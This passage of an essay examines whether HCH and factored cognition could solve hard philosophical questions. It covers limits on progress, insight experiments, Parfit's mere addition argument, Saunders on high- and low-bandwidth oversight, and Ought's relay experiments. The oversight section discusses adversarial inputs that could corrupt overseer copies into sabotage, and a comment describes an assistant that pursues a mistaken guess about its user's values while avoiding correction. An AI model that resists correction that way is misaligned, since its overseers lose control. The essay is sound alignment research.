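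How much the first limit matters depends on how much a good answer helps. Harth gives each question a difficulty d and represents Hugh's progress by a number that has to reach d. Harth argues that a good answer takes Hugh a smaller fraction of the way when the question is harder. If the fraction were always c, 1/c answers would be enough for any question. Harth supports this argument by comparing three problems. One good answer nearly solves an easy exercise about dividing complex numbers. In a harder exercise from later in the same textbook, learning what a technical term means is only a small step. On the unsolved question of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, one more fact about primes barely helps Hugh.

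Harth found it more plausible that each answer adds a fixed fraction of the progress Hugh has already made, because people ask better questions as they come to understand a problem. For example, someone without a microphone for a video call may spend a while thinking about how to get one before she realises that her phone has one, and asks whether the call could run on the phone. If f(t) is the progress after t answers, then

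$$f(t) = f(t-1) + c\,f(t-1) = (1+c)\,f(t-1).$$

Starting from f(0) = 1 and applying this t times gives

$$f(t) = (1+c)^t.$$

Suppose c is 0.1 and Hugh has time for 60 questions. He can then handle questions of difficulty up to 1.1⁶⁰, or about 304. A question of difficulty 305 is too hard for him even if all his helpers answer perfectly, so the induction fails there, and adding more levels to the tree doesn't help.

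Now suppose that the solitary thinker gets only a thousandth as much from each question, because she spends a few seconds on it. Her progress after t questions is 1.0001ᵗ. She passes Hugh when

$$t > \frac{\ln 304}{\ln 1.0001} \approx 57{,}200.$$

At five seconds per question, this takes her about 80 hours, which leaves the rest of her hundred years for questions that Hugh can never answer.

This result depends mostly on the factor of a thousand. Doubling c to 0.2 raises Hugh's limit to about 56,000, but the solitary thinker still passes him after roughly 54,700 questions. A thousand may also be much too low. In the tree with five helpers per node and six levels below the root, each answer Hugh receives takes 3,906 hours of work, nearly three million times the five seconds she spends on a question. If such an answer were worth a million of her questions, she would need about 57 million of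 them to catch up, which would take about forty working years. But Hugh can ask only five questions in that tree, which limits his growth to a factor of 1.1⁵, or about 1.6.

The model also assumes that progress is a single number, that c never changes and that nobody forgets anything. If the solitary thinker kept up her rate for a hundred working years, her progress would be a number with more than 6,000 digits, so c presumably falls as people run out of good ideas. Harth himself described real progress as discontinuous and highly variable. In philosophy it may even be unclear whether someone has moved forward or backward, since a good objection can leave them with less of a theory than they had the day before. The model shows why perfect helpers might not be enough, but we can't use its numbers to determine whether a given philosophical question is out of reach.

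### Ways around the limit

Hugh could ask a helper which questions to ask. He did this in the copying example, where his first helper saved him a good deal of time by telling him to separate two senses of "be me". Harth calls these meta-questions and doubts that they solve the problem. People usually find a good question by trying to answer worse ones, so finding the ideal questions should be about as hard as solving the original problem. Harth's own first two questions about factored cognition each led to an essay, and he realised only after writing them that the questions were poor.

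A helper with a large tree could make such false starts on Hugh's behalf and report only the question that worked. But every node in the helper's tree has the same one-hour limit. Hugh would also need new advice as he learned more, and each time he would have to explain what he had learned. Harth notes that people tend to imagine asking a meta-question just once, at the start, when there is nothing to explain.

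Harth also argues that nobody would get stuck if people could always find a useful smaller question. When he is stuck, he wants a new angle on the problem more than the answer to any particular subquestion, and he suspects that finding new angles may be most of the work.

Another way around the limit is to arrange the hours one after another, which Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls iteration. Each person receives the problem, the previous person's partial answer and the number of turns remaining, and can leave notes for the next person, limited by the time available to write and read them. Weak HCH already permits something similar, since Hugh can ask a helper to continue from his notes, and that helper can do the same.

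In Harth's model, progress would continue even with bad notes. Suppose Hugh reaches 304 and his notes preserve 1 per cent of his understanding. The next person starts at about 3 instead of 1 and finishes at about 925, the one after that reaches about 2,800, and the total keeps tripling every hour. The chain stalls only if less than one part in 304 survives each handover. This is an argument against Harth's pessimism, but it assumes that notes can convey ever more understanding. A real person with an hour can absorb only a limited amount from notes, and time spent reading them leaves less for new questions. Ought later ran relays of this kind on programming puzzles. If the chain is available, the seriousness of the alternating problem depends almost entirely on the translation problem.

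### What text leaves out

When Hugh receives an answer that took a thousand hours of work, he has only read the result, not done the thinking. Harth's main worry is about skills that people acquire only by going through many examples, which include most of what we call intuition. Someone who has considered two hundred imaginary cases about personal identity may quickly see which features of a new case matter. They can write down a few rules of thumb for Hugh, but if rules of thumb could capture the skill, they probably wouldn't have needed two hundred cases. The difficulty about Ramanujan's practice therefore also arises inside the tree.

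Written answers also lose information because the writer doesn't know what the reader needs. Suppose a copy of Hugh, three levels down, has to say whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. He decides that it is, but notices that the answer seems to be a matter of convention. This could change Hugh's view of the whole question about copying people, since that might be a matter of convention too. But the copy was asked only about the ship, so he sends up his answer and leaves out the remark. Harth believes that a central concept in his own essays began as a footnote, which a helper with a narrower task might have cut.

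Strong HCH would help with missing context, since Hugh could go back to the copy and ask what else he had noticed. Harth accepted that it deals with this problem but didn't think it solved his others. Whether he was right depends on how long each copy lasts. A copy who lasts a year can build up intuitions, but then the task is no longer divided into short ones. A copy with thirty minutes can explain himself more fully but can't get much practice.

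Harth tentatively concluded that an HCH tree would not be superintelligent, at least if it could not simply try every possibility. He was 85 per cent confident that Ought would not demonstrate something like solving the hardest exercise in a textbook with a structure resembling strong HCH, where each participant was new to the material and had at most thirty minutes. Before writing the essays, he would have said 50 to 60 per cent. He had no inside knowledge of Ought's plans. His prediction seems to have come true, but Ought appears never to have run this test, so the outcome is little evidence of whether such a tree would have solved the exercise.

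It would have been a useful test, because textbook exercises have known answers and the hardest ones require people to get used to new concepts. Success would have been good evidence against both of Harth's problems, but failure would have been harder to interpret, since bad instructions or clumsy software could also have caused it.

Harth was more hopeful about debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges a disputed step. He put the chance that debate would avoid failing for some fundamental reason at about 80 per cent. The harder textbook exercise he had used earlier is a good illustration. Its proof uses ideas that most people have never met, but one of the seven steps says only that

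$$\lambda^2 + \lambda + 1 = \left(\lambda + \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \tfrac{3}{4},$$

which anyone who remembers school algebra can check. In a debate, an AI has already found the proof. In HCH, Hugh and his copies would have to find it themselves, and that is the part Harth thought they might be unable to do.

### Experiments on insight

Harth relied mostly on observing his own thinking. Psychologists have run experiments on the related question of whether people solve some problems by a process they can't follow or report. If they do, it would be harder for a node to assess its progress and report it to other nodes.

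In *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987) asked people to mark every 15 seconds, on a scale from cold to hot, how close they felt to a solution. Some problems were classic insight puzzles. In one, a prisoner in a tower has a rope half as long as he needs, but he escapes by dividing it in half and tying the two parts together. The solution is that he splits the rope lengthwise. The other problems, such as moving discs between pegs or, in the second experiment, school algebra, could be solved in steps.

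People's ratings tended to rise gradually before they solved an algebra problem, but rose much less before they solved an insight puzzle. The difference was moderate. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the ordinary problems always showed the more gradual rise, the figure was 0.26 in the first experiment, with 19 usable participants, and 0.35 in the second, with 39. People were also poor at predicting which insight puzzles they would solve. The correlation between their advance rankings of the problems and their later success was 0.40 for algebra but only 0.08 for insight puzzles, too little to distinguish from chance. They expected to solve 59 per cent of the insight puzzles but solved 34 per cent.

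For HCH, this suggests that a node may run out of time just before the answer would have come, and honestly report that it was getting nowhere. Hugh would also struggle to decide which branches deserved more hours. But sudden insights don't always take long. The second experiment gave people only four minutes per puzzle, which fits within an hour, and several people in a tree can work on the same puzzle. If each has a 34 per cent chance of solving it, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 87 per cent. This assumes that they succeed or fail independently, and exact copies of Hugh would need different starting hints to come close to independence.

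Metcalfe and Wiebe also admitted that they had no well-defined criterion for an insight puzzle. They proposed using the pattern of ratings as the definition, but then the pattern can no longer count as a discovery about such puzzles. Later studies have let people say when they had an insight. *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles* (Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues, 2018) reports a more abrupt rise for riddles that people solved with an "Aha!" experience. But when 51 people tried to explain 32 short films of magic tricks, their ratings of how close they were to a solution did not differ between the tricks they said they had solved by insight and the others.

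The experiments on putting thoughts into words are closer to the translation problem. In *Thoughts Beyond Words*, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) gave students six minutes for each insight puzzle and interrupted them after two. During the break, some wrote down how they had been trying to solve the puzzle and others did a crossword. The writers solved 35.6 per cent of the puzzles and the crossword group 45.8 per cent. A second experiment added a group who worked without a break. That group solved 51.2 per cent, the crossword group 47.5 and the writers 37.3, so the crossword had not helped and the writing seemed to have done harm.

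In two further experiments, talking aloud the whole time they worked hurt students on insight puzzles but made almost no difference on step-by-step problems. In the last experiment, the students who talked did 35 percentage points worse on the insight puzzles and less than 2 points worse on the others. When the experimenters also advised students to look for a new approach if they felt stuck, talking hurt them on both kinds of problem. Schooler and colleagues concluded that words draw attention to the parts of a problem that are easy to describe, which hinders processes that people can't report.

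Other researchers had trouble finding the effect. Weisberg and Jessica Fleck found that talking aloud did no harm on a well-known puzzle about attaching a candle to a wall. Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty, in *Verbalization and problem solving*, noted that at least two of the three insight puzzles in the talking-aloud experiments were partly spatial, while the comparison problems were mostly verbal. They gave 80 students 32 insight and non-insight problems, with each type split evenly between spatial and verbal. The silent group did better on 14 of the 16 spatial problems but only 3 of the 16 verbal ones. Whether a problem required insight made no difference. Nkenguruke (2026), in *The impact of different verbalization protocols on insight problem solving*, had only 28 participants and found that verbalising slowed people on spatial problems but did not change how many problems of any kind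 they solved.

Researchers still disagree about whether talking aloud impairs insight. Kiyokawa and Dienes (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Verbal Overshadowing Effect on Insight Problem Solving*, reanalysed earlier data with a statistic that can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence, and concluded that some studies had been wrong to report no effect. Macchi, Poli and Caravona (2025), in *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems*, then found a very large effect. In their study, 13 per cent of the people who talked aloud solved an insight puzzle, against 57 per cent of those who kept silent. On a puzzle about replacing letters with digits, talking raised the success rate from 30 to 80 per cent. But the study used only one puzzle of each kind and 30 people in each group, and participants had to explain their procedure as well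 as voice their thoughts. Explaining is known to change how people think, so the result may not apply to people who simply think aloud.

A copy of Hugh would have one advantage over these participants, since he can think silently and write only at the end. But knowing that he will have to write may still affect him. In the first experiment by Schooler and colleagues, the writers were already somewhat behind before they had written anything, though the gap was too small to rule out chance. Philosophy is also mostly verbal, and the evidence from Gilhooly and colleagues suggests that performance on verbal problems suffers little or not at all. The benefit that Macchi and colleagues found for step-by-step work suggests that writing may even help with parts of philosophy, such as tracing what follows from a set of assumptions.

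Short tasks may also help people avoid getting stuck on failed approaches. Schooler and colleagues cite a review in which 12 of 18 studies found that people solved problems better after a pause, although the crossword break in their own study didn't help anyone. One explanation for the benefit is that people forget their failed approaches faster than they forget the problem. A fresh copy of Hugh would start without any memory of failed approaches, unless the notes he receives are full of them.

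All these experiments used puzzles rather than philosophy. The puzzles took minutes, needed little special knowledge and had answers that the experimenters knew, so the results don't show what happens to an insight that depends on months of preparation, which is the case that worried Harth. Correct solutions were also usually easy to recognise. Most people who think of splitting the rope lengthwise see at once that it works, but in the second experiment by Schooler and colleagues, a few students wrote down the correct solution to one puzzle during the break without recognising it. That seems much more likely to happen in philosophy. A copy of Hugh could mention the distinction that the whole tree needs without he or the copy who reads his reply noticing it.

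## The objection that checking steps separately misses faults in the whole argument

A tree of small tasks might be able to check a good argument even if it can't find one. Seven people could check Harth's textbook proof by taking one step each, much as strangers can check the card trick. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai calls mathematics the opposite of philosophy in this respect, because any debate in mathematics can be settled by a proof.

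Philosophers also judge an argument by its conclusion. If the conclusion is bad enough, they may decide that one of the premises is false before they know which. Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, describes how they usually attack a moral theory. They imagine a situation, work out which act would be right according to the theory, and point out that most people would confidently call it wrong. Utilitarianism, for example, holds that an act is right if no alternative would lead to more well-being. It follows that punishing an innocent person could sometimes be right, which outraged the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. But someone who sees the premise without this consequence may find it reasonable.

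Probability theory makes the point more exact. If premises A₁ to Aₙ together entail a conclusion C, anyone whose degrees of confidence are consistent must satisfy

$$1 - P(C) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(1 - P(A_i)\bigr).$$

If a person's beliefs are consistent, their doubts about the premises of a valid argument must add up to at least their doubt about the conclusion. Suppose three copies of Hugh judge one premise each, and each copy is 95 per cent confident in its premise. Their doubts add up to 15 percentage points, so Hugh should be at least 85 per cent confident in the conclusion. If he would give it only 10 per cent when asked directly, he has made a mistake somewhere. The three copies can't tell, because none of them knows what the conclusion is.

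### Parfit's mere addition argument

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a famous example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The version here uses invented numbers for how well people's lives go, where 100 is an excellent life, 1 is one barely worth living, and anything below 0 is worse than no life.

In world A, 1,000 people live at a welfare level of 100. World A+ contains the same 1,000 people, now at 101, and another 1,000 who would otherwise never have existed, at 40, which is still a good life. The two groups have never heard of each other, so neither has treated the other unfairly. Asked which world is better, a copy of Hugh chooses A+ because everyone in A gains and the extra people are glad to be alive.

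World B also has 2,000 people, but all live at 75. The average in A+ is only 70.5, so B has more total well-being, and it is equally distributed. Another copy of Hugh says that B is better than A+. A third copy gets a question that doesn't mention people: if B is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, is B better than A? He says yes.

The argument then repeats from B. Each round raises the existing people's level by 1 per cent, adds an equal number of new people at 40 per cent of the old level, and then puts everyone at three-quarters of the old level. After n rounds there are 1,000 × 2ⁿ people at a level of 100 × 0.75ⁿ. Sixteen rounds lead to world Z, where about 65.5 million people live at a level of about 1. By the same reasoning, Z is better than A. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion, and many people reject it.

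The 16 rounds contain 32 comparisons between neighbouring worlds. Every copy who made one gave a sensible reply, but none saw A and Z together, so a factored evaluation would accept the argument. If Hugh had to choose between 1,000 excellent lives and 65.5 million lives barely worth living, he would probably choose the excellent lives and conclude that the argument had gone wrong somewhere.

Hugh could be mistaken about that. Some philosophers accept the conclusion, partly because they doubt that anyone can properly imagine so many lives. Judging the steps separately has an advantage here, since a judge who doesn't know the conclusion can't reject a sound step because he dislikes where it leads. But Hugh has a strong opinion about A and Z, and a tree with questions only about neighbouring worlds leaves it out.

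An argument can also go wrong between steps because a phrase changes its meaning. In Parfit's own version the original people stay at 100, and he claims only that A+ is *not worse* than A, so the two worlds may just be hard to compare. This is enough to show in a single round that B is not worse than A, but the rounds can't be chained together. Someone may feel that being a lawyer on £50,000 is not worse than being a musician, and that being a musician is not worse than being a lawyer on £60,000. It doesn't follow that being a lawyer on £50,000 is not worse than being one on £60,000. A judge who reads "not worse than" as "at least as good as" would chain all 16 rounds together, even if every judge of a single round had read the phrase correctly.

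### Adjusting principles and judgments to each other

Once Hugh notices the conflict, he has to decide what to give up. Many moral philosophers would look for a reflective equilibrium, the state people seek by adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, trace the idea to Nelson Goodman's work on logic. Goodman thought that people rightly change a rule if it permits an inference they won't accept, and rightly reject an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls applied this to justice in 1971. He started from considered judgments, which people are confident about and haven't formed in ignorance, in the heat of emotion or out of self-interest. Even these may have to change. An equilibrium is wide if it also takes in rival theories and the arguments for them, including arguments from beliefs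 about psychology, economics or what a person is.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the method with an imaginary woman called Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She considers two principles. The first is that society should maximise total well-being, which means taking from the rich and giving to the poor. The second is that society should give everyone fair access to social advantages and let people keep what they deserve, under rules that benefit the worst-off. Oona is also convinced, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward and that people's economic choices deserve respect.

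Copies of Oona could compare one principle with one conviction at a time. They would report that the well-being principle probably clashes with the convictions about reward and choice, while the other principle fits nearly everything after small changes. These reports seem to favor the other principle, but Oona also believes that determinism is true and that therefore nobody is morally responsible for anything. If so, nobody deserves a reward, and she could keep the well-being principle by giving up the two convictions that clash with it. She then remembers that she trusts her ethical beliefs more than her views on the metaphysics of free will, so she restores the two convictions.

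The individual comparisons were correct throughout, but their importance changed, and the copies who made them couldn't have known that. Oona then meets the argument that people can be entitled to things without deserving them, and changes "deserve" to "entitled to" in her preferred principle. Some of the copies' reports are now about a principle she no longer holds.

A report that everything fits might not settle the matter either. Eggleston quotes Rawls's remark that people may want to revise their judgments after learning which principles lie behind them, even if the principles fit perfectly. For example, Hugh might discover that one simple principle explains all his verdicts about punishment, and be ashamed of that principle.

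Eggleston would loosen the test. He thinks a moral theory can be in harmony with an intuition it contradicts, provided the theory implies that having the intuition is morally good. A utilitarian might say that punishing an innocent person is occasionally right, but that the world goes better if people feel sure it never is. A copy who reported that the theory contradicts the intuition would be correct, but on Eggleston's view the contradiction alone wouldn't count against the theory.

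How serious this is for factored evaluation depends on an unresolved dispute in philosophy. Defenders of reflective equilibrium usually hold that no moral belief is fully justified unless it fits with the person's other beliefs. If they are right, a judge who sees only one moral premise can't establish that it is justified. But Kauppinen and Hirvelä also describe philosophers who think that some moral beliefs are self-evident, or that people can perceive some moral facts directly. On those views, a judge could properly approve a premise without seeing the rest of the argument. On a middle position, a belief needs both some credibility of its own and a good fit with the person's other beliefs. A judge who sees only the premise could then assess its own credibility but not its fit.

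Kauppinen and Hirvelä suggest that reflective equilibrium may be less a source of justified beliefs than a way to gain moral understanding and be able to justify one's convictions to others. They also define reflective equilibrium as requiring a person to know that their beliefs fit together. A tree could arrive at claims that fit together perfectly without any copy of Hugh knowing that they do.

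### A node that asks whether the claims fit together

The obvious reply is that a tree doesn't have to judge only single steps. Hugh can ask a helper whether the claims fit together. For the mere addition argument, the helper could receive this list:

1. Addition: A change that benefits everyone alive and adds people with worthwhile lives is an improvement.
2. Levelling: Of two equally large populations, one with a higher total and equal shares is better.
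3. Transitivity: If P is better than Q and Q is better than R, P is better than R.
4. Quality: A vast population with lives barely worth living is not better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

These claims can't all be true, because the first three imply that the fourth is false. An able person could probably discover this in an hour, and certainly could with a hint to try a sequence of small changes. The task is still small, so the reply succeeds in this case.

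However, it only works if the helper gets all four claims at once, because any three of them can be true together. Someone who ranks populations by total well-being can accept every claim except Quality. Someone who ranks them by average well-being has to give up only Addition. Ranking populations by their best-off member is a terrible theory, but it conflicts only with Levelling. Someone who denies Transitivity can keep the other three. So helpers who compared the claims two or three at a time would find nothing wrong. A position with 30 claims contains 435 pairs and 27,405 groups of four. A large tree could check them all, but a conflict may involve more than four claims.

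The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several impossibility theorems that make the problem harder to avoid. One of them uses five conditions that are weaker than the claims above. Roughly, they say:

- A population in which everyone is equally well off is better than another of the same size if all its members are better off than anyone in the other.
- A tiny gain for one person doesn't justify reducing many excellent lives to lives barely worth living.
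- It isn't better to keep one person slightly higher up at the price of leaving sufficiently many others much worse off.
- There is some number of bad lives that would be no better to add than any number of good ones.
- For some number of terrible lives, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

Most people would accept each of these by itself, but given mild assumptions about levels of well-being, no ranking of populations satisfies all five.

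A helper with an hour might well fail to find the contradiction, since Arrhenius's proof goes through a long series of intermediate populations. But the proof is mathematical, so once someone has it, different people can check its steps separately. Factored evaluation could therefore establish quite reliably that Hugh has to give something up.

It is less suited to telling him what to give up. For that he needs to know why he believed each condition and what else he would lose with it. In simple cases he could still manage. If helpers wrote 500 words about each of the four claims above, Hugh could read all 2,000 in about ten minutes. But Oona's example has 11 claims before she revises any of them, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that it covers only a small fragment of her views and leaves out the arguments behind her background beliefs. A summary can report how confident a helper is in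 a claim, but Hugh may need to revise that confidence after seeing the rest. He could send a revised claim back to a helper, ask what follows from it, and then revise another, but with five questions an hour he could make only a few revisions this way.

Somebody also has to think of asking for the comparison between A and Z. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) raised a similar problem about AI safety. Christiano had described people who each work for a day and pass around each other's phone numbers, without any of them knowing what the whole group is doing. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who produces Chinese sentences by following rules without understanding them. Yudkowsky argued that the people in the bureaucracy may all be good, but their goodness applies only to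 what they understand. Likewise, Hugh's belief that Z is worse than A can't affect the result unless one of his copies has to compare them.

Christiano replied that he had never assumed good parts make a good whole. He wanted to combine people in ways that made the group more capable without introducing the kinds of optimisation that cause trouble. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can divide mental work, and hoped to settle this by testing simple tasks on which their intuitions differed.

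### Mistakes that every copy makes

So far the judges have all been competent at their own steps. If a judge gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting all n steps right is pⁿ. With p = 0.95 and 20 steps,

$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36.$$

If an argument passes only when every judge accepts their step, and each judge independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound step, a sound argument of 20 steps would pass about 36 per cent of the time. For it to pass 95 per cent of the time, judges could wrongly reject only about one sound step in 390.

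Asking several people about each step helps a great deal if their mistakes are independent. The majority of three such judges is right 99.3 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of judging every step correctly from 0.36 to 0.86. Using five judges per step raises it to about 0.98 but requires 100 judgments. The Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785 that if independent judges are each more likely to be right than wrong, their majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. But if they are each more likely to be wrong, voting makes things worse. When each is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time.

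Now suppose that one percentage point of each judge's 5 per cent error comes from something that misleads everybody at once. Five judges per step then get the whole argument right with probability 0.81. A million judges per step would do hardly better, because they can't exceed

$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82.$$

Copies of Hugh are close to the worst possible group for this purpose because they all share his blind spots, such as caring too much about equality or being unable to imagine large numbers of people. Philosophical mistakes seem especially likely to be shared in this way. Rereading an argument often exposes a slip in reasoning, but a misplaced intuition usually feels just as convincing the second time.

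Filtering out unreliable judgments beforehand is only a partial remedy. Kauppinen and Hirvelä distinguish between excluding judgments from sources the person considers unreliable and excluding those from sources that really are unreliable. Hugh can only do the first. Oona set aside her belief that the US economic system is unjust because she suspected she might envy the very rich. If she hadn't suspected this, she and her copies would probably all have kept the belief.

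The same mistake can also affect several steps. If the 32 comparisons in the mere addition argument were independent, judges who were each right 95 per cent of the time would get them all right with probability 0.19. But the comparisons repeat the same two questions with different numbers. If Hugh has a 0.95 chance of being right about each kind of question, and he answers all questions of one kind alike, he gets everything right with probability 0.90. Long arguments of this sort are therefore less fragile than the formula for independent steps suggests, but Hugh's agreement in round 16 adds almost no evidence beyond his agreement in round one.

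Yudkowsky compared amplification to a neural network that plays Go a little better when it runs for longer. Developers could train a second network to reproduce the result of a long run, then repeat the process with that network. Without an outside score, though, there would be no way to check whether the play was still improving. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers that way.

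Using people with different backgrounds would make their mistakes less alike, although the result would no longer be Hugh's own considered view. It may also help to ask the same Hugh a different question. His copies all prefer A+ to A and B to A+, but a copy asked to compare Z with A rejects the conclusion that such preferences lead to. This conflict shows that the copies share at least one mistake, which no number of votes on the individual steps would have revealed. If all of Hugh's intuitions were wrong in the same way, this method would not reveal the mistake either.

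### How much a judge should see

Christiano was reluctant to show judges more, though this seems a natural remedy if they miss faults because they see too little. William Saunders (2018) explains why in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. Some input might persuade a person to sabotage the group, and that person could then pass it on to others. Saunders's first example of such an attack is a misleading philosophical argument.

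The danger grows with the size of the tree. If each copy has one chance in 10,000 of meeting an input that corrupts him, a tree of 781 copies has a 7.5 per cent chance of containing at least one corrupted copy. In a tree of 19,531 copies, the chance is 86 per cent. One corrupted copy near the bottom may do no harm, but he might write something that persuades the copy above him.

Saunders distinguishes two kinds of oversight. With high-bandwidth oversight, a person has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the material as they can. With low-bandwidth oversight, the person sees only inputs from a limited set, small enough for others to test in advance, and can pass longer material to other copies without looking at it. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably wouldn't. Saunders calculated that this range corresponds to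 between 10 and 38 words of typical English.

"Would a perfect copy of me be me?" has eight words, so it would fit. Addition, Levelling, Transitivity and Quality come to 65 words, even without their names, so a copy working under this restriction couldn't read all four claims at once. But the conflict appears only when all four are present. He could refer to the claims by number and ask others to examine them in pieces, but he would need a way to find the conflict without anyone seeing the whole list.

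Saunders also noted that if there are only 100 million possible inputs, one could write down the person's response to each and replace the person with the resulting table. This would take about 830 working years at one minute per response, but it is possible in principle. So anyone who doubts that a very large number of table look-ups could do philosophy should also doubt that low-bandwidth oversight could. Saunders's view implies that developers would need Dai's white-box approach after all, though with high-bandwidth oversight they could perhaps still leave part of the problem to the people in the tree.

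In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Dai objected that people can use some of their knowledge only when they see a whole task. A translator knows far more about two languages than she can put into rules, and much of that knowledge comes to mind only when she sees a complete sentence. If several people translate fragments, none of them can use it. Dai thought the same was probably true of understanding what someone means and knowing how to help them. A person with a shallow grasp of a language often doesn't notice that a sentence is ambiguous, so a group of such people would take requests too literally without realising it.

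The comments below his post contain an accidental example. Christiano had warned against dividing the question of how to act into "What does the user want?" and "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question sounds harmless, but together they could produce an assistant that pursues a mistaken guess about the user's values and avoids being corrected. One commenter misunderstood the point of his example, having assumed that any answer about the user's values would include how uncertain it was. Another reader had been confused too, according to the commenter. Both knew the subject well and had the whole text in front of them. The commenter guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers were confused.

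Christiano proposed to use small contexts anyway and let the system get missing knowledge from outside, for instance by consulting a human translator. Dai replied that the same problem arises with the outside expert. Showing the expert large pieces of material may corrupt them, while showing only small pieces won't get the system all the information it needs. He saw no clear way to do it safely. Another commenter was unsure whether any middle amount of context would be both safe enough and informative enough. In philosophy, outside experts also disagree, so the system would still have to decide whom to believe.

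How much this loss matters depends on whether explicit reasoning can eventually replace what people take in at a glance. Saunders quotes Christiano's report of a game in which two people argue about a picture the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because it has pointed ears, then that an ear consists of two lines meeting at a certain angle, and so on down to a single pixel that the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed that the honest player could win quite easily. A commenter objected that this works only if the judge can understand the difference between the possible answers. People can reliably tell two similar faces apart without being able to say how. Hugh's conviction that A is better than Z might be like recognising a face, or he might be able to give his reasons after enough questions.

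Another commenter suggested a compromise in which people who can read freely design the rules for a more restricted system and then hand over to it. This would expose them to fewer dangerous inputs. For example, a tree of 10¹⁵ people might be safe and large enough to produce the design, even if a tree of 10²⁰ would probably fail. But if a harmful argument had already misled people in the smaller tree, their design could contain that argument and mislead the people who checked it.

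Saunders became more nervous about the whole approach after working through these problems. He warned against combining the intuitive appeal of high-bandwidth oversight with Christiano's optimism, which was mainly about low-bandwidth oversight. He also thought that if people who can read freely fail to divide up a task, people who see only a few words will fail too. If those who can read freely succeed, the tasks could perhaps be divided further, but someone would still have to show how.

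## Ought's experiments on solving problems in short, separate turns

A chain of people who each work briefly on the same problem might get around Harth's alternating problem, because a new person always has more time. Ought tried this between September and November 2018. Programmers took ten-minute turns on a mathematical puzzle, and each passed code and notes to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work.

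The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website with mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. One of the simpler problems asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. For 5 there are six ways, from 4 + 1 to 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1, but for 100 there are more than 190 million. Let p(n, k) be the number of ways to write n without using any number larger than k. Some of these sums contain k and the others don't, so

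$$p(n, k) = p(n-k, k) + p(n, k-1).$$

A program can apply this rule repeatedly until the numbers are trivially small. The answer is p(100, 99). In a relay, one player could find the rule and the next could turn it into code without knowing what it was for.

The first player in each chain received only the problem. Each later player worked in the same document and code editor, and the chain ended when someone computed an answer that Project Euler's automatic checker accepted.

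### Four solutions in 48 hours

In all, 103 programmers volunteered. They worked for about 48 hours altogether, starting 40 problems and solving four. Of the 40 problems, 25 had chains of more than five people. In a progress report that December, Ought (2018) gave slightly lower totals of 98 users and 47 hours, and counted 281 turns.

The organisers estimated that one of their players, working alone, would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Even at 90 minutes each, that player would have solved 32 problems in 48 hours. But most of the problems got too little time for a fair test. The 40 problems received 281 turns in total, an average of about seven turns, or 70 minutes, per problem, and some would have taken a single person longer than that. Some of the volunteers also couldn't have solved such problems alone. Ought did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work, and concluded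 only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient.

### Long notes, a hidden bug and a primality test

In the relay, players solved a problem called Prize Strings in three turns by building on each other's work. Seven people made good progress on another, Empty Chairs, but didn't finish it.

One player compared the relay to dropping a problem and coming back to it later, which is how long reflection is also described in the argument for HCH. If the notes didn't explain what to do next, the player had to spend time working it out. Some problems came with a ten-page document that listed everything people had tried but gave no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the whole ten minutes.

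Notes like these can stop a chain completely. Suppose each player adds one page, which takes everyone after them a minute to read. The first player has ten minutes for new work, the second has nine and the eleventh has none. However many people join, the chain can never contain more than

$$10 + 9 + \dots + 1 = 55$$

minutes of new work. With turns of 30 minutes, the total would be 465 minutes, more than eight times as much. Someone can get the chain moving again by spending a turn on shortening the notes, and some players did this. They then had to guess what later players would need, so the translation problem came back.

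The same player made the most progress when there was a clear next step. On one problem about prime numbers, the program needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. The test took about ten minutes to write and didn't require understanding the full problem. It's also clear what such a test should do, and anyone can try it on 91, which is 7 × 13, and on 97, which is prime.

Finding a mistake is harder to separate from the rest of the work, since it often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain, with 41 people, worked on a problem about numbers that contain all ten digits and whose neighbouring digits differ by one. The program tracked the digits in each number, but one line failed to record the first digit. This line was still wrong when the last player finished, and it probably contributed to the failure.

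A small test on ten-digit numbers might have exposed the bug. Only one of them, 9876543210, has both properties, because the same digits in ascending order would start with a zero. A program with this bug would presumably miss that number, because its only 9 is the first digit, and would find none. The habits that Ought thought had helped included writing tests for parts of a solution and using part of each turn to organise things for the next player.

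Even the solved problems may not show that players built on each other's work. In a second-hand account, one participant said that progress mostly didn't accumulate, and eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the notes and solve the whole problem in a single turn. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, had predicted before anyone played that 45-minute problems might be solved roughly this way. Prize Strings seems to have been a joint effort, but it's unclear how many of the other three solutions were.

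### What the relay could not test

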